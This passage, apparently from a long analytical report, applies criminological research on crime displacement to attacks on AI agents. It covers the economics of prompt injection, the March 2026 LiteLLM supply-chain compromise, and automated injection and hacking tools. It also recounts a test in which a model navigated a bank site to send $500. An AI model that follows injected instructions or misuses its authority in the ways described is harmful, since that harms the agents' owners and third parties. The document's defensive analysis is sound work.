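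In Mexico, the same device was introduced very differently. Ford had exclusive use of it and, from 2001, fitted it free to certain new models in four states. Dealers publicised the scheme in the local media, so thieves could recognise a protected car by its model and age. Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without the scheme, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, which offset 18% of the thefts the trackers prevented. The rise was steepest in states within about 320 kilometres, where the risk went up by 156%.

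The thieves apparently wanted particular models rather than just any car. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the trade in stolen parts, since a door from one model usually doesn't fit another.

The 18% covers only thefts of the same models in other states. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear move to other models within the four LoJack states, but thieves stole almost 3,900 of those a year, and the estimated change has a margin of error of about 460 thefts either way. All 119 thefts could have moved to those models without the study detecting it. Theft convictions also rose by about 10% in the LoJack states. The rise was not statistically significant and may have been chance, but it could also mean that the police were catching more car thieves or that car thieves had turned to other thefts.

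The American and Mexican results suggest that hidden protection benefits everyone nearby and that visible protection shifts some of the crime elsewhere. The countries and research methods also differed, so visibility may not explain the whole contrast. But the Mexican scheme alone provides some evidence about hidden protection. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not see who had stopped paying. The reduction in theft was 51% in a car's first year and 44% in its second, so covering 60% of the cars worked almost as well as covering all of them. Some thieves may not have known that owners could cancel, though.

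### New cars only, or every car

Steering locks show what happens when protection spreads slowly. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compared West Germany, Britain and the United States. West Germany required the locks on new cars and most motorcycles from July 1961, and on those already on the road within a year. Thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles in 1963 than in 1960. An older, often-repeated figure of a 63% fall in car thefts is wrong, because the 1960 total included motorcycles and the 1963 total did not.

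British manufacturers agreed to fit the locks only to new cars, and by January 1971 the agreement covered every model. Between 1969 and 1973, the share of stolen vehicles that were new fell from 20.9% to 5.1% in one sample. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and total thefts across the country rose by 42%.

Displacement can't explain the 42% rise in thefts, because a theft that moves from a new car to an old one leaves the total unchanged. Something else was driving thefts up, and it would have affected older cars even without displacement. Combining the sample's shares with the national total gives a rough limit on displacement's effect. For every 100 vehicles stolen in 1969, 79 were older ones. On the same scale, thieves stole about 135 older vehicles in 1973. If new cars had kept their 1969 share, thieves would have taken about 22 more of them in 1973. Even if thieves replaced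 every one of those with an older car, displacement would account for only about 40% of the extra thefts of older cars.

*Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, a British study of the same change, concluded that owners would benefit fully only if manufacturers secured the entire class of cars at once. The British theft rate leveled off as the older cars disappeared. Only 37% of cars in London had the locks in 1973, and researchers expected 81% to have them by 1980. Over the next decade, the rate of vehicle theft rose by about a fifth, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Some of the increase in thefts from inside vehicles came from victims reporting more of them and from cars having better radios. The police also recovered a shrinking share of stolen vehicles, which Webb took as a sign that casual thieves had given up but professionals had not.

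West Germany's law did not apply to the slowest mopeds, and the lock on a motorcycle was easier to break because handlebars give a thief more leverage. By 1980 mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of vehicles stolen there.

Engine immobilisers repeated the British pattern on a smaller scale. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) describes a Dutch study estimating that immobilisers caused at least 60% of the fall in car theft, or 40% after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. The study measured this switching on cars sold between 1995 and 1998, when thieves could still find plenty of older ones. Farrell expects this switching to have dwindled by the time almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser, which is plausible but was not measured.

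Farrell also points out that manufacturers often fitted immobilisers to the most frequently stolen models first, and thinks this explains why theft began to fall while most cars were still unprotected. A company that can't protect all its agents at once could start with the ones that hold the most valuable keys. This would reduce an attacker's average gain much faster than protecting agents in random order.

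### Chip cards and cash machines

A chip makes a bank card hard to copy, but the number on the front still works on a website or over the phone. Britain moved to cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. Fraud in British shops fell, while fraud without the card present grew, and thieves also used copied magnetic stripes in countries where shops still accepted them. Online shopping was growing quickly in the same years, so online fraud would probably have grown even without the chips, although people often cite this as a clear case of displacement. To estimate how much fraud had moved, researchers would need to compare online fraud with online spending.

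The chip protected only one way of using the card, so the card number was as valuable as before for every other use. Stripe's tokens for agents don't have this weakness, because each token works with only one seller.

Gangs, mostly from the Netherlands, blow up cash machines in Germany and drive home. One common explanation is that Dutch banks had protected or removed many of their own machines. Investigators quoted in Cyprus Mail's *The great cash crash* (2025), a Reuters report, also mention Germany's many cash machines and fast motorways. German figures alone therefore can't show how many attacks Dutch security displaced.

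The German government told the Bundestag (2025) that attacks on cash machines rose from 157 in 2015 to a peak of 496 in 2022, then fell to 461 in 2023. A later answer, the Bundestag's *Sprengung von Geldautomaten in den Jahren von 2005 bis 2025* (2026), gives 269 for 2024. The attackers got cash in 144 of those, about €13.4 million altogether. The average attack, including failures, brought in roughly €50,000, which helps to explain why a gang would travel.

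Germany had only 115 attacks on cash machines in 2025 by November. Its banks had spent more than €300 million on security, including fog machines, locked lobbies and dye that makes banknotes unusable. In Austria, however, attacks had risen from 13 in 2024 to 29 in 2025. Germany's federal police told Reuters that this was probably "a squeezing-out effect from Germany". Prosecutors linked attacks in Vienna to a Dutchman who had earlier stolen €220,000 from machines near Frankfurt.

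The shift to Austria looks small relative to the fall in Germany. Germany had 154 fewer attacks than in 2024 and Austria had 16 more, about a tenth as many. The 2025 counts stop in November, and scaling them up to a full year raises this ratio to about 15%. Some gangs may have gone to other countries, but others stopped because their members were in prison. Attacks in Berlin fell from 44 in 2024 to six in 2025. The city's government attributed this to convictions in an answer to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Berlin accounts for a quarter of the national fall, so the dye and fog don't explain all of it.

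The decline continued into 2026. In July, R+V Versicherung's *Zahl der gesprengten Geldautomaten sinkt deutlich* reported that the number of cash machines broken into had fallen by almost 70% in two years. n-tv's *Rückgang der Geldautomaten-Attacken geht weiter* (2026) reported a further fall in North Rhine-Westphalia, which borders the Netherlands and had 182 attacks in 2022. By then Austria was also pursuing the gangs. An Austrian Interior Ministry magazine describes coordinated raids in the Netherlands and Malta in late 2025.

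### Why attackers abandon a method

A thief who can inspect every target will look for the easiest one. Most internet attackers can't inspect each target, because they deal with thousands or millions at once. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this difference to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many have obvious weaknesses.

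They argue that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so nobody does it, and attackers mostly leave alone the customers who use their dog's name as a password. A kind of attack can therefore be unprofitable even when many profitable victims exist. If the same is true of agents, attackers could give up stealing keys from them while some agents still held keys.

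Herley later added that if profitable targets become ten times rarer, an attacker's return generally falls by more than a factor of ten, because the remaining ones are also harder to pick out. For example, if a set of clues identifies a profitable target 90% of the time when one target in 100 is profitable, the same clues will be right 0.09% of the time when only one in 100,000 is.

This reasoning applies best when each target takes some work to attack. Herley contrasts these attacks with scalable ones like phishing, where doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Hidden text on a popular web page is also scalable, so a shortage of profitable agents would discourage the attacker less.

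### One agent in five, or four in five

An invented example shows how coverage and visibility interact. As in an earlier example, one attempt in a thousand works, a success brings $50, and each attempt costs two cents. Attackers make a million attempts a month against 100,000 agents. Protected agents have nothing to steal. If attackers can recognise protected agents, they aim every attempt at the unprotected ones. Otherwise, they spread their attempts evenly across all the agents.

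| Agents with protection | Can attackers tell? | Payoff per attempt | Attempts on each unprotected agent | Successful thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 cents | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% | Yes | 3 cents | 12.5 | 1,000 |
| 20% | No | 2 cents | 10 | 800 |
| 80% | Yes | 3 cents | 50 | 1,000 |
| 80% | No | −1 cent | 10, until attackers give up | 200, then none |

When attackers can see which agents are protected, they steal as much as before, and at 80% coverage each unprotected agent faces five times as many attempts. Hidden protection leaves no agent worse off. At 20% coverage, it prevents a fifth of the thefts. At 80%, it makes the attack lose money, so even the 20,000 agents that still hold something valuable become safe once attackers notice their losses and stop.

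The attack stops paying when the hidden protection covers more than this share of agents:

1 − c / (p × V)

Here c is the cost of an attempt, p the chance of success and V the gain from an unprotected agent. In the example, the share is 60%. It would be 98% if an attempt cost a tenth of a cent, which may be more realistic for text on a web page. Attackers will leave at a lower share if they can make money another way. If they could earn 2.5 cents per attempt by phishing people, they would switch once 20% of agents had hidden protection. That would help the owners of agents but harm the people who get the phishing emails.

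The table understates how well visible protection works, because it assumes that attackers can find unprotected agents for free. Suppose it costs one cent to check whether an agent is protected. At 20% coverage, attackers need an average of 1.25 checks to find an unprotected agent, and the payoff per attempt falls to 1.75 cents. At 80% coverage, they need five checks and lose two cents per attempt. Visible protection can therefore protect everyone if coverage is wide and checking is expensive enough.

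LoJack could work with trackers in only 2% of cars because a thief who took the wrong car risked prison. An attacker who picks an agent without keys loses only two cents. Fake keys that alert investigators would be more like LoJack's trackers. Suppose 2% of agents held one, and an attacker who stole it lost $2,000 worth of equipment and accounts. This would add an average of four cents to the cost of each attempt, so attackers would lose about one cent per attempt on average. In practice, investigators would fail to trace many attackers, so more agents would need fake keys.

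### What attackers can find out

Suppose one vendor advertises that its agents never hold keys, while its competitors' agents still do. A website can sometimes recognise which company's agent is visiting, so an attacker could show hidden instructions only to the competitors' agents. The attacker would need to write little that is new, since a few templates already account for most known injections. The competitors' customers might then be worse off, as car owners were in the Mexican states without LoJack. This is conjecture, but attackers could learn from the advertisement which vendor's agents to avoid.

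Keeping quiet would not necessarily solve the problem, because copies of an agent usually come with the same default settings. An attacker can install one and see where its keys are stored, whereas a thief who finds a tracker in one car learns nothing about the next. Protection can stay hidden only if it varies between customers of the same product, for example because some firms use a broker and others don't. Attackers should know that many agents have nothing to steal, but not which ones. American car thieves were in that position, since they could learn that LoJack had come to their city but not which cars had it.

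If every agent had the protection by default, it wouldn't matter whether attackers could see it. But vendors may not make it the default on their own. NBER reports that owners of cars with LoJack and their insurers received less than 10% of its total benefit, because most of the thefts it prevented would have happened to other people. Too few owners therefore bought it. A company that protects its agents in a way attackers can't see would also have trouble getting customers to pay for the protection, because much of the benefit would go to those customers' competitors.

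Visible protection should be easier to sell, because the buyer keeps more of the benefit. Ford joined the Mexican scheme hoping to sell more cars, but Gonzalez-Navarro found that the protected models did not gain market share. Ford cancelled the scheme in 2006 to save money. A legal requirement like West Germany's avoids both problems, but it also makes people pay for protection when their agents have nothing worth stealing.

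### Following the keys

The Mexican thieves looked for the same models elsewhere. Similarly, an attacker who sells cloud keys may look for another source of keys rather than start cheating shopping agents. When a firm moves its keys to a credential broker, the broker becomes an obvious target.

Herley (2010) argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who work on one target at a time need value to be both visible and concentrated in a few places. A broker that serves many firms meets both conditions. Suppose it holds cloud keys for 1,000 firms, and each key is worth $2,000 to a thief. A break-in that costs $100,000 to attempt and works one time in ten would bring in $200,000 on average. An attacker would not spend $100,000 to steal one firm's key, which is worth only $2,000.

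LiteLLM is an existing example of such a concentration. According to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), this open-source software lets programs send requests to many model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud companies, through a single interface. It needs its users' keys for those services to send the requests.

On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). Both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions, and announced a clean release on 30 March (*Security Update*, 2026). In an advisory, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP, and said the group had probably got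 in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws.

LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before the attack, according to NetSPI. That averages about 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because many systems stay on an older version and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The download count also doesn't show how many keys the attackers got or what they earned from them.

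If a prompt injection hidden in text reached 88,000 agents and worked on one in a thousand, the attacker would control 88 of them. A malicious package, by contrast, doesn't depend on a model following instructions, because it runs as ordinary code on the machine that loads it.

The LiteLLM attack in March 2026 shows that attackers already considered this kind of software worth attacking. It was not displacement, since plenty of agents still held keys at the time. If developers move keys from agents to a few large brokers, such attacks will become more rewarding.

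Developers can limit this by giving each customer a separate broker, so that one break-in exposes only one firm, and by storing keys that permit very little. Firms can also wait before installing new software. A firm that always waited a day would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, because the company and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. But it would also get urgent security fixes a day late.

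### Staff, software flaws and who pays

The bicycle repair firm's assistant can now lose at most $350 to a thief, but an attacker could instead write to the firm's bookkeeper, posing as a supplier whose bank account has changed. The assistant's payment limits would not apply there. Switching would be easy for someone who already writes deceptive text. If Proofpoint is right that deceiving people still works well, many criminals would just be returning to what they did before.

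The effort required would limit some of these attacks. A generic phishing email can be sent to many people, but a convincing letter about a particular supplier takes research, so an attacker would write one only if they expected to make more than a few hundred dollars from it. AI may be making that research easier.

The firm could reduce the payoff from deceiving either the assistant or the bookkeeper by putting the limits in its payment system instead of in the assistant. If the accounting software blocks payments to a new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a known number, the check applies whichever of them the attacker fooled. The phone calls would take time, and the bookkeeper, who pays the rent, would still need a higher daily limit than the assistant.

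An attacker might also exploit an ordinary software flaw in the firm's website or in the broker. This takes different skills from writing hidden instructions, so pranksters and small-time fraudsters seem less likely to try it than people who already steal keys for a living. Removing keys from the assistant doesn't fix such flaws, but an attacker who breaks into the computer running the assistant will find no keys there.

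Displaced attacks may fall on people who are less able to bear the loss. When new cars in Britain had steering locks, thieves turned to older cars, which Webb notes are more likely to belong to poorer people. If attacks on agents were displaced, the victims might be sole traders who use an old or free agent with its access keys in a settings file, or employees who take the blame for a transfer they were tricked into making.

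The harm can also be much larger than the attacker's gain. In the Vienna attacks, the thief got away with €89,000 and caused €1.5 million in damage, according to Cyprus Mail. Suppose a vendor prevents 100 thefts of $50 from its agents, and the attackers instead commit 20 frauds against people who lose $500 each. The number of crimes has fallen by 80%, but the victims' total loss has doubled from $5,000 to $10,000.

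## Does evidence about human offenders hold for automated attacks?

The evidence holds only in part. Displacement is usually incomplete because searching for a new target takes effort, learning a new method takes practice, and most offenders know few alternatives. Software now does much of the searching and some of the learning, often for a few dollars or less, so attackers could change targets and methods more easily than burglars or car thieves did. But software can also attack many kinds of target at once, so attackers have less reason to move when one kind stops being profitable. Nobody has measured either effect among people who attack AI agents. Turning a successful attack into money still takes human work, though some attackers have goals other than money.

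### Faster and cheaper, but not new

In September 2026, software makers were fixing security flaws at a record rate, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen comparably. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise". Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns programs that use AI agents to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in. Developers originally made these programs for authorised security tests.

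Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agents worked faster than unaided human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures immediately and were cheap to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The agents were also easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

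This is close to the NCSC's forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI would make existing techniques more effective rather than create new ones. The forecast may not hold for long. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December, after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

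In the attacks the NCSC described, attackers used AI agents as tools rather than targeting them. These attacks show how much easier an attacker's work has become, but not whether anyone switched to them from attacking agents. If attackers keep using familiar weaknesses, defenders can still guess where displaced attackers would go, such as to forgotten keys and unprotected services.

### Searching for targets

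A burglar who finds one house protected has to go and find another. Florêncio and Herley argued that a similar effort protects many weak targets online, because finding the ones worth attacking costs more than they would yield. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models weaken this protection. They contrast deep attacks, which take a lot of work on one valuable target such as a bank, with broad attacks, which use the same simple method on millions of people. Attackers could rarely combine the two because a person had to study each victim, but a model can now do some of that work.

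To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. People seldom look for flaws in such small programs because so few users would be affected. The model reported 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three serious ones. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. They thought this was too expensive to attract criminals, since even companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws.

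Some more recent tests were much cheaper. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports costs of about nine cents to examine a software package and five to eight cents for each working exploit. *Mako* (2026) describes a system that worked through 104 web-hacking exercises for $478.99, or about $4.61 each. These tests involved different software and different flaws, so they don't show how fast the price is falling. Carlini and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing models on a single task, finding passwords in emails. GPT-4o mini did this better than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4 did at launch.

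Well-defended targets remain expensive to attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that buyers pay millions of dollars for complete attacks on modern phones and browsers, and argues that these prices won't fall to the cost of running a model.

Most agents are not defended like that, and cheap searching would make the unprotected ones easier to find. In the earlier example, four out of five agents held nothing worth stealing, so attackers needed five checks at one cent each to find one that did, and they lost two cents per attempt. If software cut the cost of a check to a tenth of a cent, the five checks would cost half a cent and attackers would make 2.5 cents per attempt.

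### Learning a new method

Barnes's cheque forger was likely to fail, or be caught, during the first few attempts at credit-card fraud. Someone attacking AI agents can practise on their own copy of an agent, where failure has no consequences, and can automate the practice. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, a system that develops prompt injections and stores successful strategies for later use. Training it cost about $20 in fees, excluding a subscription to an AI coding assistant.

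Attackers can also copy what others have learned. The FBI has warned about Artex, the hacking program that received the most attention in the NCSC's post. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Its developer removed it from GitHub in October, but the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says that copies and a commercial version kept it available.

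*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives a different picture, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI had helped skilled people more than beginners, who got more use out of ready-made scripts. Users also had trouble with the safeguards on commercial models, and complained that it was hard to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week.

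Most of this evidence is older than Artex, so it may be out of date. But Artex could also be seen as another, more powerful ready-made script. A beginner who can download it has little need to learn how it works. The safeguards also matter less if, as the NCSC reports, attackers can use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers.

Attackers still have to repeat some learning. *Agent Against Agent* notes that attacker models trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly against models they weren't trained on, and that training one against a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100. An attacker who moves to a different company's agent may have to pay this again. The expense would discourage someone hoping for a few $3 payments, but hardly anyone hoping for $2,000.

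### Knowing few alternatives

Eck's idea of familiarity decay predicts that offenders will stay close to what they know. But a language model can suggest methods that a criminal has never tried, and may be able to carry them out.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on the website of an international bank. They assumed an attacker had put malicious code on the site, and asked Claude to send $500 from a customer's account. Claude navigated the site's menus and forms with 11 clicks and seven text entries, which cost about $3. The researchers relayed its commands by hand, and in a real attack the bank would have asked the customer to confirm a payment to a new recipient.

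The test matters because an attacker who wants to misuse an agent's authority first has to find something valuable the agent is allowed to do. If a model can work that out for a few dollars, more attackers may switch from theft to misuse. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about login cookies. Websites have become better at stopping thieves from using stolen cookies on another computer, but a model can act from the victim's computer instead. Tactical displacement could therefore be more common among attackers who use AI than it was among car thieves. This is an inference from what models can do, and nobody has observed attackers making the switch.

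### Attacking everything at once

Automation could also reduce displacement. A burglar who gives up on one street has time to try another, but software can attack many targets at once, so blocking it at one may not lead to more attacks on the others.

In an earlier example, an attacker earned $20 an hour by stealing keys and could earn $10 by phishing, so they started phishing only when the keys were gone. If software did both jobs, the attacker would already be phishing as well. Removing the keys would then cut their income without causing any more phishing. The recipients of the phishing emails would be no better off than under displacement, but the firm that removed its keys would not have made things worse for them.

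This argument assumes that nothing else limits attackers. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a warning issued in December, says people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. If an attacker can supervise only ten attacks at a time, they still have to choose which ones to run, and will replace an attack that stops paying with the next best one.

### When attempts cost a tenth as much

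To make an attack unprofitable when each attempt costs c and has a chance p of success, a developer has to keep the gain below

c / p

If the cost of an attempt falls tenfold and the chance of success stays the same, this limit also falls tenfold.

The bicycle repair firm's assistant can now lose at most $350 instead of $7,500. Suppose it is also hardened so that only one attempt in 20,000 works.

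| Cost of an attempt | Average cost of a success | Profit from $350 | Profit from $7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $400 | −$50 | $7,100 |
| 0.2 cents | $40 | $310 | $7,460 |
| 0.02 cents | $4 | $346 | $7,496 |

At two cents an attempt, the $350 cap makes the attack unprofitable. At 0.2 cents, the firm would have to cut the cap below $40, and at 0.02 cents below $4, which is barely enough to buy a brake cable. A cap alone stops deterring attackers once c / p is lower than the smallest amount the agent needs to do its job. The $350 cap would still limit the firm's loss, which would otherwise be $7,500.

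The firm could also restore the deterrent by making the assistant ten times harder to fool, or by stopping attackers before they make thousands of attempts. Hardening and detection therefore matter more when attempts take little effort, even for a developer who prefers to limit the reward.

Costs of this size are plausible. *AutoPI* (2026) reports making about 100 injection attempts a minute on two graphics processors, compared with about two a minute for PIMiner. At an invented rental price of $6 an hour for the two processors together, each attempt would cost a tenth of a cent. That leaves out the cost of running the targeted agent, which the victim would pay in a real attack. It also leaves out the cost of getting the injected text in front of the agent, which could be much higher for a private mailbox than for a web page.

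### Somebody has to collect the money

Criminals seem to have found less use for AI in the last steps of a fraud. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied 373,024 posts and comments in nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, up to January 2026. Of the 1,102 that mentioned AI, 682 were about hacking and only eight were in the two communities devoted to banks and money laundering. Those two communities are small, but they also mentioned AI less often, in about one contribution in 2,200, compared with one in 100 in the hacking community.

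People may use AI without discussing it. But posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud, which Sundriyal and colleagues took as a sign that the work is complicated. Hughes and colleagues likewise describe cashing out and administration as barriers to running a larger criminal business. In 2026 they found forum users who announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

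These human costs could keep a cap useful even when attempts cost almost nothing. Suppose each success costs the attacker a further amount k, perhaps to pay someone to collect stolen goods and resell them. The attack then pays only if the gain is greater than

k + c / p

If k is $50, a $50 cap makes the attack unprofitable no matter how cheap the attempts become. The bicycle firm could not run on $50 a day, but an agent that buys office supplies might.

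The $50 cost deters small thefts only if the attacker pays it for each one. Someone who receives a thousand cryptocurrency payments of $3 can launder the whole $3,000 at once, for a few cents per payment. A go-between who takes a percentage doesn't deter small thefts either, because the fee shrinks with the theft. The protection is strongest when an attacker has to collect goods in person or needs a new go-between for each bank transfer. A developer can push attackers toward these methods by not letting an agent pay in cryptocurrency, though some sellers accept nothing else.

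Asking a person to approve payments helps in a similar way, and the FBI recommends it (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A convincing false invoice might still get through, but each attempt would risk alerting the firm.

Automating an attack also leaves the risk of arrest, because the person who collects the money can still be sent to prison. Thousands of attempts may leave more evidence for investigators, although an attacker in a country that rarely prosecutes such crimes may not worry about arrest.

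### Attackers who don't want money

Carlini and colleagues consider only attackers who want money, but they give examples of attackers with other motives. The Morris worm, an early program that spread across the internet, was written out of curiosity. In 1996 hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Governments attack computer systems to spy on or disable an adversary.

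Criminologists distinguish instrumental offenders, who commit a crime to obtain something, from expressive offenders, who find the act itself satisfying, perhaps because they are angry or bored. Criminologists expect instrumental offenders to move elsewhere when a crime no longer gets them what they want. Andresen (2010), in an encyclopedia entry on displacement, argues that only rational offenders are displaced and that others carry on as before. Pranksters who plant text on web pages seem to fit the latter group, since they lose nothing when agents stop holding keys.

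Andresen's division is too sharp, since vandals can respond to changes in opportunity too. Vandalism fell across a whole English bus fleet when children thought that more buses had cameras. Developers can also make vandalism less rewarding. Cornish and Clarke's catalogue lists cleaning off graffiti alongside ink tags as a way to deny benefits, because a vandal whose work disappears overnight has no lasting result to show. A firm that quickly restores files deleted by its agent may similarly frustrate an attacker who wanted to cause chaos.

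Easier attacks could create new vandals even if no existing vandals are displaced. A bored teenager who would not spend a week learning to attack agents might spend five minutes running a downloaded program.

Protesters and publicity seekers may not want money, but many are instrumental because they want an audience. The people who posted pro-Iran messages from famous Instagram accounts needed those accounts to reach one. A spending limit on an agent would make no difference to them, but an agent that cannot publish anything without approval offers them little, so they would probably look for another account with many followers.

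States also attack for instrumental reasons, but they are harder to discourage. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A state that wants particular information may not care whether an attempt costs two cents or $2,000. The bicycle firm's mailbox might be worth $50 to a thief, but much more to a spy if the firm repairs bicycles for defence ministry staff.

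Deleting old emails would still keep the staff's names and addresses from both the thief and the spy. The thief could then look for any other mailbox worth $50, while the spy would have to find another way to learn about the same people, perhaps through the ministry's other suppliers. Displacement may therefore be more likely with spies than with thieves, but also easier to predict, because spies have fewer targets to choose from. This is conjecture, and it would be hard to check because spies try not to be noticed.

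## How could anyone tell whether attacks had moved?

Researchers could count attacks on protected agents, on similar unprotected agents and on a control group, before and after the protection is added. Criminologists combine such counts into a ratio that shows how much of the drop in attacks on protected targets was offset by a rise elsewhere. Nobody has published this comparison for AI agents. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to find companies that will share their figures and a control group that displaced attackers would ignore.

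### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, used this ratio, the weighted displacement quotient, to evaluate burglary-prevention schemes in Britain. The formula is

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

For agents, A is the number of attacks on the protected group, B is the number on a group that attackers might move to, and C is the number on a control group, which shows how attacks would have changed without the protection. The numbers 0 and 1 mean before and after the protection was introduced.

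Suppose attacks on protected agents fall from 100 to 60, attacks on similar unprotected agents rise from 200 to 210, and the control group stays at 1,000. The quotient is

(0.21 − 0.20) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.25

Protected agents had 40 fewer attacks and unprotected agents had 10 more, so displacement offset a quarter of the gain. The table shows what other results would mean if the protected and control groups had the same counts.

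| Attacks on unprotected agents | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 150 | 1.25 | Unprotected agents benefited even more than protected ones |
| 200 to 180 | 0.5 | Unprotected agents benefited half as much |
| 200 to 200 | 0 | No displacement or diffusion |
| 200 to 210 | −0.25 | Displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain |
| 200 to 240 | −1 | Displacement cancelled the whole gain |
| 200 to 250 | −1.25 | The increase was larger than the gain |

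The conclusion can depend on how attacks on the control group changed. If those attacks had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, we would expect attacks on the unprotected agents to rise by 10% as well, to 220. A rise to only 210 would then suggest diffusion of benefits, and the quotient would be 0.2.

The quotient is unreliable when the protection has had little effect. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, studied whether rebuilding public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., had moved crime to the surrounding streets. In one comparison, property crime at a Washington site had barely fallen relative to the control area. Dividing by a number close to zero gave quotients of −46 and −60, which are little use for estimating how much crime moved. Cahill did not calculate the quotient where crime at the site had risen, and calls the results only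 descriptive.

The quotient also doesn't come with a margin of error. If attacks arrive independently, a rise from 200 to 210 could easily be chance. Researchers would need nearly 20 times as many attacks in each group to distinguish this amount of displacement from chance. They might need even more because one person can put the same hidden text on hundreds of pages, so it would be better to count each such campaign once.

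### What counts as nearby?

*Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) points out that online criminals can move their operations very easily. For agents, a "nearby" target should therefore mean one that can be attacked by a similar method for a similar reward. If someone uses hidden web text to steal an agent's cloud key, the nearest alternative is another agent that reads web pages and holds a cloud key.

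*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police (Guerette 2009), gives three conditions for choosing a group in which to look for displacement. Offenders must have a logical reason to move there, the group must not be so large or small that a change would be hard to see, and no other prevention measure should be affecting it. Researchers can use several groups but should choose them in advance, because if they search enough groups, one will probably show an increase by chance.

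A vendor that moves its purchasing assistants' keys to a credential broker could keep these counts:

| Count | Role in the study |
|---|---|
| Attempts to steal keys from assistants with a broker | Protected group (A) |
| Attempts to steal keys from similar assistants without one | Target displacement (B) |
| Attempts to place false orders through assistants with a broker | Tactical displacement (B) |
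| Phishing emails to the same firms' staff, and attacks on the broker | Attacks elsewhere (B) |
| Hidden text that tells assistants to write nonsense | Control (C) |

The vendor would calculate a separate quotient for each B. Pranks could make a good control because pranksters have no reason to care where an agent's keys are, but they should still write more prank text as agents become more common. Pranks would be a poor control if they became less popular for some other reason.

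### A staggered rollout

The vendor could introduce the broker gradually, for example by moving 1,000 of its 12,000 customers each month in random order. It could then compare customers who had switched with those still waiting, much as researchers did with Missouri's welfare cards. Random order matters because the vendor might otherwise start with the customers who had suffered the most attacks, and attacks on them might have fallen anyway.

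Comparing the two groups of customers is not enough, because displacement or diffusion may also change the number of attacks on customers still waiting.

To detect these effects, the vendor could protect 20% of customers in some countries and 80% in others, choosing the countries at random. Unprotected customers in the 80% countries should suffer more attacks than those in the 20% countries if attacks are moving, and fewer if attackers are giving up. This works only if attackers treat the countries as separate, perhaps because they write their hidden text in different languages.

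The study should run long enough for attackers to adapt. Guerette recommends a long follow-up but notes that most evaluations of crime prevention cover less than two years after the measure begins.

### Decoy agents

Decoys let researchers observe attackers without putting customers at risk. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes decoys that imitate model servers, agent gateways and other AI services. They give prewritten replies and never run anything an attacker sends. In the first deployment, the decoys received a program for collecting cloud credentials from three sources. They can also offer a fake key and record its use.

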